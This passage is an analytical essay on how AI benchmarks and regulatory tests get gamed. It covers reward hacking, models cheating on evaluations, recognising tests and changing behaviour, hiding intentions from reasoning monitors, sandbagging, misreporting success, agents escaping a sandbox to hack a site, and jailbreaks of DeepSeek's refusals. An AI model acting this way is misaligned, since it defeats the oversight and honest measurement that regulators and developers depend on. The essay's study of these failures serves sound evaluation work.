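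Private questions did not stop Tier 4 from saturating in 14 months. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* likewise found that keeping test data private made no difference to saturation, although benchmarks curated by experts resisted it better. Held-out tests can still prevent memorised answers, but a model that has really improved will saturate them too.

### From leaderboards to legal tests

Customers notice when a model gets better at coding or mathematics, so developers have good reason to improve those skills even if no benchmark measures them. They have less reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. The real progress on FrontierMath may therefore be a poor guide to what a safety benchmark would achieve. Safety also has no equivalent to solving an open problem with a proof that a computer can check, which provided the clearest evidence of real progress in mathematics.

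A legal pass mark also rewards developers differently from a leaderboard. Each extra point on a leaderboard may win customers from a rival, but a pass mark gives firms no reason to score above it. A firm just below the mark could face much stronger pressure than on any leaderboard, because failing would keep its model off the market.

Regulators have stronger tools than benchmark operators against some kinds of gaming. When Meta submitted a special version of its model, LMArena could only criticise the company and change its own rules, whereas a regulator could impose a fine. But a regulator would find it harder to drop a bad test. OpenAI abandoned two coding benchmarks by publishing a web page about each, while the EU needed years to replace its emissions test. Developers could also challenge a legally required test in court if a large share of its questions turned out to be wrong.

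Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *Strategic Classification* and has written a book on benchmarks, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked questions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. A regulator could do the same for its own test. The second score would be especially useful, because a model that scored 80 on the full test but 65 on the clean questions would deserve a closer look before approval.

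Some companies also use benchmarks in their own safety rules, where a high score can be unwelcome. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says the company used software engineering ability to help judge whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of risk from acting on its own. If a law attached extra duties to such a level, a developer might prefer its model to score badly. Leaderboards provide no evidence about this, because everyone who enters them wants a high score.

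## Laboratory tests: models that cheat or recognise the test

Companies choose whether to submit a special version or publish only their best score, but an AI model can also adapt to a test without anyone at the company intending it. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If a coding task counts as solved when certain checks pass, an attempt that disables the checks gets the same score as one that repairs the code, so training makes both behaviours more common.

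Researchers call this *reward hacking*. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers have encountered it more often as they have used reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development. An AI model can also learn to recognise a test as a side effect of ordinary training, whereas Volkswagen's cars needed special software to recognise an emissions test. In March 2026 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that o3 and newer models reasoned increasingly about their own situation over the course of training meant to improve their capabilities.

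The two organisations later tested whether a model does what it believes the grader rewards, in an experiment described in 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026). Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file, in a task it could finish only by editing that file. A late training version of o3 broke the promise in 87 per cent of cases when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The result comes from one version of one model in an artificial dilemma, but the behaviour is close to the best response that the theory assumes, with the grader in the regulator's place.

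### How often models cheat

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the US government's test records for cases where a model had solved a task in a way that defeated the purpose of the measurement. They counted these cases as cheating whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, at least 0.3 per cent of the records contained a success that came from cheating. The highest rate was 4.8 per cent, on an internal benchmark where models sometimes crashed a server instead of exploiting the flaw they were meant to find.

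Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts attempts as well as successes, so its rates are higher. In its tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system without going outside set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

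| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance could move each figure by two or three points. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. An AI monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so AISI treats the figures as lower bounds. Staff also check transcripts by hand, and as far as they know, no cheating has inflated the capability results they publish.

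Without such checks, cheating can greatly inflate scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. A regulator with a pass mark of 40 per cent would have approved a model with those average results, even though more than a third of its passes came from cheating.

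Stricter instructions, including a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more. The rate therefore depends partly on how the evaluator phrases the task, and a regulator would have to use the same wording for every company before comparing them.

A high score on a hacking test usually counts as a sign of danger, so cheating makes a model look more dangerous than it is. For a safety regulator, that is the less harmful error. In a test of whether a model does its work reliably, cheating would hide the failures the regulator wants to find.

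Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. NIST cites an experiment with deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks, in which more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear trend across companies and thinks that training methods matter a great deal. The question is hard to settle partly because both people and AI judges make mistakes in identifying cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids these mistakes by planting loopholes in tasks so that software can record when a model uses one, though the count is reliable only for the planted loopholes.

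### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to look for shortcuts. OpenAI has found that penalising a model during training for shortcuts it mentions in this reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions rather than behave better.

Under such a penalty, the model can score better by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them in its reasoning, and a grader that relies on that reasoning cannot distinguish the two.

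Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them in its written reasoning. After training with the penalty, it takes 60 and mentions 36. Mentions have fallen by 60 per cent, but shortcuts have fallen by only 40 per cent. A developer who still assumed that the model mentioned 90 per cent of its shortcuts would estimate that it took 40, and so miss 20 of the 60. The written reasoning would have become a worse guide to behaviour because training had acted on it, much as the money supply became a worse guide to inflation once central banks targeted it.

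A regulator could cause the same damage by setting a limit on suspicious statements in a model's reasoning. Developers would then have a reason to train models not to make them, and investigators would lose a source of evidence that is useful mainly because no reward or penalty depends on it.

Models' written reasoning was never a complete record. When AISI examined cheating in its own tests, models often had not reasoned about the cheating in writing. When asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

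### How often models recognise a test

Researchers usually measure *test recognition*, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, by counting how often the model says it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a comparison that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research published in June 2026. The laboratory put models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu through a well-known Anthropic test in which a fictional scenario threatens the model's goals or continued operation. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 per cent for test recognition. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives a score of 60 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Chinese models had scored near zero a few months earlier.

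Scenarios this dramatic may be easier to recognise than an ordinary test, so these rates may not apply elsewhere. Models can also identify less dramatic tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-research benchmark it was being tested on and then obtained the answers.

Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop alone does not show whether the newer model recognises fewer tests or recognises as many and mentions fewer. OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

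Anthropic examines a model's internal activity to avoid relying on what the model writes. cheema (2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the readings linked the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate how much this recognition affected behaviour, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe.

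### When recognition distorts the result

Recognising a test is a problem for a regulator only if it changes how the model behaves. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tried to separate recognition from its effects. They compared how six models, acting as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, so these tests understated the models' safety.

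They then changed what the models were told. Stating that the agent was in a test made no significant difference. Naming the test's true objective raised success substantially, and naming a false one lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often named the wrong objective. A developer could therefore raise its score by helping the model guess what a test is about, without making the model any safer in ordinary use.

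A small experiment on a newer model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and these figures cover a single environment.

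The distortion is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, multiplied by how much recognition changes its behaviour. The table shows this calculation for peralice's figures, on the assumptions that both models recognise 80 per cent of tests, that recognition has the same effect as the added line, and that neither model suspects a test in ordinary use.

| Model | Cheating in ordinary use | Cheating when it recognises a test | Average test result |
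|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 12.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 53.8% |

The test understates cheating by about 22 percentage points for Fable 5.2 and 3 for the other model, although both recognise the test equally often. A regulator that allowed a cheating rate of up to 15 per cent would approve Fable 5.2, even though its actual rate is more than twice that limit.

Recognising tests can also make a model appear to improve between rounds when it has not. If Fable 5.2 recognised only half of the tests, its result would be 20.5 per cent. A later version that recognised 80 per cent of them but behaved the same in use would appear to have improved by eight points.

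No standard correction will work, because the direction of the error varies. Hsu and Arnesen found models that looked less safe in tests, while peralice found one that looked more honest. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, also raises the possibility of *sandbagging*, in which a model underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities. A regulator would have to measure the effect separately for each model, and probably again after each round of training.

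### Whether low cheating rates will last

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates on 1 December 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs 20 models through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each model cheats. The scenarios use 11 environments and repeat each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). They also cover behaviour other than cheating on a grader. For example, one agent that was asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

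OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8 per cent. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had rates of 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. Differences this large suggest that reinforcement learning does not inevitably produce cheating and that developers can reduce it. But a low average can hide frequent cheating in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent.

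OpenAI and Google released these models before the tracker's public ranking appeared, so they had little chance to fit the models to it. Developers will face more pressure to do so with future models, now that customers and journalists can compare the figures. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents developers from training on the exact tasks. They can still train on similar scenarios, and a model might learn to behave well only in situations that resemble a test of honesty.

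InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 the same cheating rate on the tracker, 4.1 per cent. On a different benchmark, designed to tempt models to cheat, peralice found rates of about 10 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose marking had accidental flaws, and peralice thinks it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Fable 5.2's lower rate on the second benchmark may therefore partly reflect an ability to recognise bait.

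The same doubt applies to an earlier success. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that training o3 to consult a written policy against scheming had cut its rate of covert actions in tests from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The company warned that the model's improved ability to recognise tests might have confounded the result.

Tests based on real failures may be more reliable. After incidents with a new model during internal use, OpenAI built tests from those incidents and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. The company does not give enough detail to compare the improvement on the tests with the improvement in use.

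Researchers can measure how agents behave in real use without waiting for a new test. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. This rate can't be compared with the tracker's rates, because most real sessions offer fewer temptations than a test designed to include them. A regulator could still follow the rate over time to see whether it fell as test scores improved.

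OpenAI acknowledges that evidence from real conversations is less open to distortion by models recognising a test, but privacy usually prevents companies from sharing it with outsiders. A regulator could instead require companies to run its checks on their own users' conversations and report the results. The companies would then produce the evidence that could be used against them, like the German banks that estimated their own risks.

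## AI rules that already contain a number

China already bases part of its approval process for chatbots on evidence that companies produce about themselves. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to register it and hand over the questions used to test it. A national standard requires the company to have at least 2,000 questions and update them every month, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of questions on forbidden topics.

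Few other AI rules come this close to setting a pass mark. American and European laws use numbers mainly to decide which models and companies have extra duties, and New York City makes employers publish a number without saying what it should be.

### China's exam for chatbots

Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the May 2024 draft, that the 2,000 questions are for a general test, in which the model has to give acceptable answers to questions about 31 risks. The 95 per cent applies to a separate refusal test, where the model has to decline questions about politically sensitive or discriminatory content. An earlier technical document, which the draft largely copied, also limits refusals of harmless questions to 5 per cent, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

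The standard's main purpose is political censorship, so "improvement" here means censoring more reliably, which many people would not call making AI safer. Under the earlier document, developers were also supposed to watch for long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons. The draft dropped that passage, so the standard gives developers no reason to work on those dangers.

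Developers write the questions, run the tests and report the results. They may hire an outside agency instead, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost none do. The monthly updates differ from the renewal that Truong and colleagues recommend because the developer fills the gaps in its own test, mainly to keep up with new censorship orders.

A company that runs its own test can also pass by luck. The technical document allows a refusal test of only 300 questions. A model whose true refusal rate on forbidden questions is 93 per cent would reach 95 per cent on about one random sample in ten, so a company that drew three samples and reported the best would have a 28 per cent chance of passing.

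The authorities run their own tests before they approve a chatbot, and these may differ from the developer's. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, says provincial regulators often require scores above the standard's minimum. It advises developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent. NetEase has a commercial interest in recommending caution, but a margin makes sense anyway. On 300 random questions, a model with a true refusal rate of 95 per cent would pass only about 57 per cent of the time, compared with about 98 per cent for a model with a true rate of 97 per cent.

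The final rules took effect in November 2025. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* reports that the Wall Street Journal found agencies that work like test-preparation services for the exam, helping companies train their chatbots to meet the censorship requirements. An agency with many clients can learn what the authorities ask from each client's attempt and use it to prepare the next client. Keeping the official questions secret is then less effective, because a company applying for the first time can pay an agency for what it learned from earlier applicants.

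There is less evidence about how chatbots behave after approval. The question banks contain no attempts to trick the model, so in principle a model could refuse a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests but answer it when a user claims to be studying foreign misinformation. Bit Wise says tricks this simple do not work on commercial Chinese chatbots. But one reader of the article reported getting detailed answers from DeepSeek by asking indirectly. On the most sensitive topic, DeepSeek started to answer and then deleted what it had written.

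That is only an anecdote, although it fits the rules, which require companies to monitor users' inputs and the model's replies as well as to train the model. A company can therefore comply partly through filters around the model, which are absent when people download the model and run it themselves. In September 2025, NIST tested downloaded DeepSeek models with a common trick for getting round refusals. The most resistant one complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Those requests mostly concerned harms that China's refusal test leaves out, so the result is better evidence about the test's narrow coverage than about whether companies cheat on it.

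### Computing thresholds

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American law to use a computing threshold. Running at their rated speed, 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips would need about a year to perform that many operations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A developer can try to rebut that presumption.

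In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). California also counts that computing, so the figure can fairly be compared with the state's threshold.

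A threshold can become less effective in this way because developers need less computing to reach the same ability, or because they deliberately stay below it. If they were deliberately avoiding it, training runs should bunch just under 10²⁶, and developers would sometimes accept a weaker model to keep a run there. Anthropic said that in many cases its models used "considerably less", which a company trying only to avoid the threshold would have no reason to do. Computing is also expensive, so a developer saves money by using less of it regardless of the law.

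Anthropic would gain little by keeping some of its models below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold, so keeping another model below it would mainly spare the company a separate report on that model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's largest models exceed the threshold and that several Opus models do not.

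The evidence therefore points to efficiency. Kaplan likewise attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. But this is one company's summary and doesn't give a total for each model, and other developers may behave differently. A list of training totals from every large developer would show whether the totals cluster near the numbers in the rules.

How a legislature should respond depends on why models fall below the threshold. If developers are avoiding it, tighter counting rules might help, but efficiency gains would bring models below it even if no developer had read the law. By Nesov's rough estimates, if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and newer methods make each operation about three times as useful, a model of the same ability would now need about 10²⁶. Another gain of the same size would reduce that to 3.3 × 10²⁵, well outside California's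 definition but still inside the EU's.

Lowering the threshold every year would keep such a model covered, but it would also cover weaker models from developers that need more computing to reach the same abilities. Heim and Koessler's advice to use computing only as a first filter is more robust than any particular threshold.

California cannot easily change its threshold. An analysis for the California Assembly lists removing the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation among the concessions that reduced opposition to the bill. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will advise lawmakers on redefining the law's scope, according to the California Legislature. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, requires a new office to update definitions as technology changes, according to KPMG (2026). The European Commission can also amend the EU's threshold without a new act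 of parliament. New York and the EU could therefore start a second round sooner than California, although their officials will still need developers' training totals to know where to set the threshold.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Employers have to judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, whereas a company can calculate whether it has crossed a computing threshold.

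The metric is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, but American employment lawyers have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, so employers know which results will look bad.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition.

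City rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. An employer that gives the software 40 per cent of the weight and an interview 60 per cent could therefore conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders cannot easily check those weights. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because a missing audit can mean either that the employer is exempt or that it has ignored the law.

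Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but low ratios would also be missing from the public record if employers that received poor results stopped using their tools, decided that the law did not apply, or did not publish. Dropping a biased tool would be a real improvement and withholding its audit would be gaming, but the published numbers would be the same either way. The same uncertainty arises when a company tests 27 versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes one score.

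The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. That difference would matter more than the impact ratio formula to a developer or employer deciding how carefully to comply.

### The dispute over perplexity

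On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use a shared measure of how well their models predict text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens, then:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all the tokens

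perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Better prediction lowers both. Developers measure them after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and before reinforcement learning.

Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike a usual pass mark, such a limit would require a model's perplexity to stay above a certain level, so a developer could game it by making the model look worse than it is, as carmakers did when they inflated their baseline emissions.

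A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a computing threshold because it still applies when training becomes more efficient. A developer that found a way to train the same model with a third of the computing could fall below a computing threshold but would still reach the perplexity limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher from METR, which evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity for this reason. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks have become obsolete, while falling loss (and so falling perplexity) has accompanied better reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

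OpenAI supported the proposal by publishing results for 13 of its models on private data from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the earlier pace, companies would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current best. At the newer pace they would reach it in about four months, which is very little time to achieve a monitoring milestone.

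Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan agrees that loss is a useful research tool but calls it a poor basis for a limit, arguing that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The next table compares pretraining loss with Anthropic's index of general capability for four OpenAI models. The figures come from Anthropic, as 极客慢生活 (2026) reports in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, an article on the Chinese site Sina Finance.

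| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule forbidding loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning, which the metric does not measure.

Pachocki had already pointed out this weakness, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a link to particular dangers and the unknown limit on how low perplexity can go. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how companies would respond. If they could no longer improve pretraining, they would have reason to put more money and computing into reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that a safety limit would increase the kind of training that has produced much of the misbehaviour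 researchers worry about. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, in which effort moves to whatever the rule does not measure.

The size of that loophole depends on how much models can improve without better pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this from models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If the result also held for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

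Ivanov doubts that the estimate will carry over exactly, since it comes from a period with no limit. Companies under a limit would work harder on everything it didn't restrict, so progress at a fixed perplexity would probably speed up.

A developer could also manipulate perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model which never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would spot that, but a milder version might be harder to find. If a model gave one correct token in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one half, its loss would rise by about 0.13. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, that rise would cancel about ten months of progress at the recent pace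 in its data.

Some changes would be hard to classify even with full access. A company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to divide text into tokens differently, and either change could also raise the model's measured perplexity. Larsen and colleagues would have outside auditors read the training code and data, then retrain the model briefly to see whether it has hidden abilities. These checks would turn a simple numerical limit into a rule that depends heavily on the auditors' judgement.

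A shared test set would make companies easier to compare, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build one without much trouble. Secrecy would matter because a developer that knew the test set could train its model to predict that particular text badly, making it look less capable. A model that had memorised the test would look too capable and might breach the limit, so developers would not gain from leaked questions as they do with an ordinary benchmark.

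Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. Capabilities could then jump if the limit were later relaxed or one company broke it, and someone could also steal the methods. They still favour the proposal as a first step, because it would gain time and the companies could amend the standard after seeing how people gamed it. They would prefer a version that also restricted the unused methods.

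Kaplan's objections are strongest against using perplexity as the only limit, which Pachocki did not propose. According to 极客慢生活, Kaplan would also consider a model's overall capability once training is complete and its tendency to evade monitoring. Adding measures would close the most obvious loophole if each had to be gamed in a different way. But capability benchmarks are vulnerable to deliberate underperformance too, and a model that evades monitoring may also evade the test for it. No company has yet bound itself to a perplexity limit, so there is no record of how companies respond to one.

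### Audits and published frameworks

Several American laws regulate AI without setting a safety score. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In California, companies design and publish their own risk practices, and the state checks what they claim. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to collect evidence while AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to know which fixed requirements would work.

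These rules give a developer no published questions to train on. But SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a developer can adapt by promising less in it. A company that promises 1,000 hours of expert testing and does 900 has broken its promise, while a rival that promises 100 hours and does 100 has complied. Over several rounds, companies could learn to replace firm commitments with vaguer ones. Comparing each new framework with the previous version would be a simple way to check whether they do.

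Companies can also adapt to the definition of an incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That looks like a gap in the law, and there is no sign that OpenAI had planned around it. In August, the company asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But developers now know that a serious event can fall outside the definition, and a company that wanted to file fewer reports could classify later events with that in mind.

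California's lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits before they passed SB 53, but the state has since moved back towards outside checks. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to new laws that certify independent verification organisations and set independence standards for AI auditors. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state also set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and use, and expand incident reporting. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

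How demanding an audit is depends on the standard the auditor applies and the auditor's willingness to report a failure. Like the factories in Gujarat that chose and paid their own auditors, AI companies could prefer auditors who accept thin evidence, which would give auditors who want more work a reason to accept it. A registry can exclude auditors with an obvious conflict of interest, but it cannot stop companies from looking for a lenient one among the rest. Assigning auditors to companies, or having a second auditor repeat some of the work, would reduce the benefit of finding one.

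Under a voluntary federal plan, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

If those standards use counts, such as the number of safety staff, completed tests or days taken to fix a fault, companies will have new metrics to meet. A developer could hire the required number of people and give them little authority, or run many easy tests. A company whose controls exceed the minimum might cut them back to it. Broader wording would reduce the number of metrics but leave each auditor more to interpret. Companies are due to hire the auditors a month before the standards appear, so they may make their choice before anyone has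 settled what an auditor must check.
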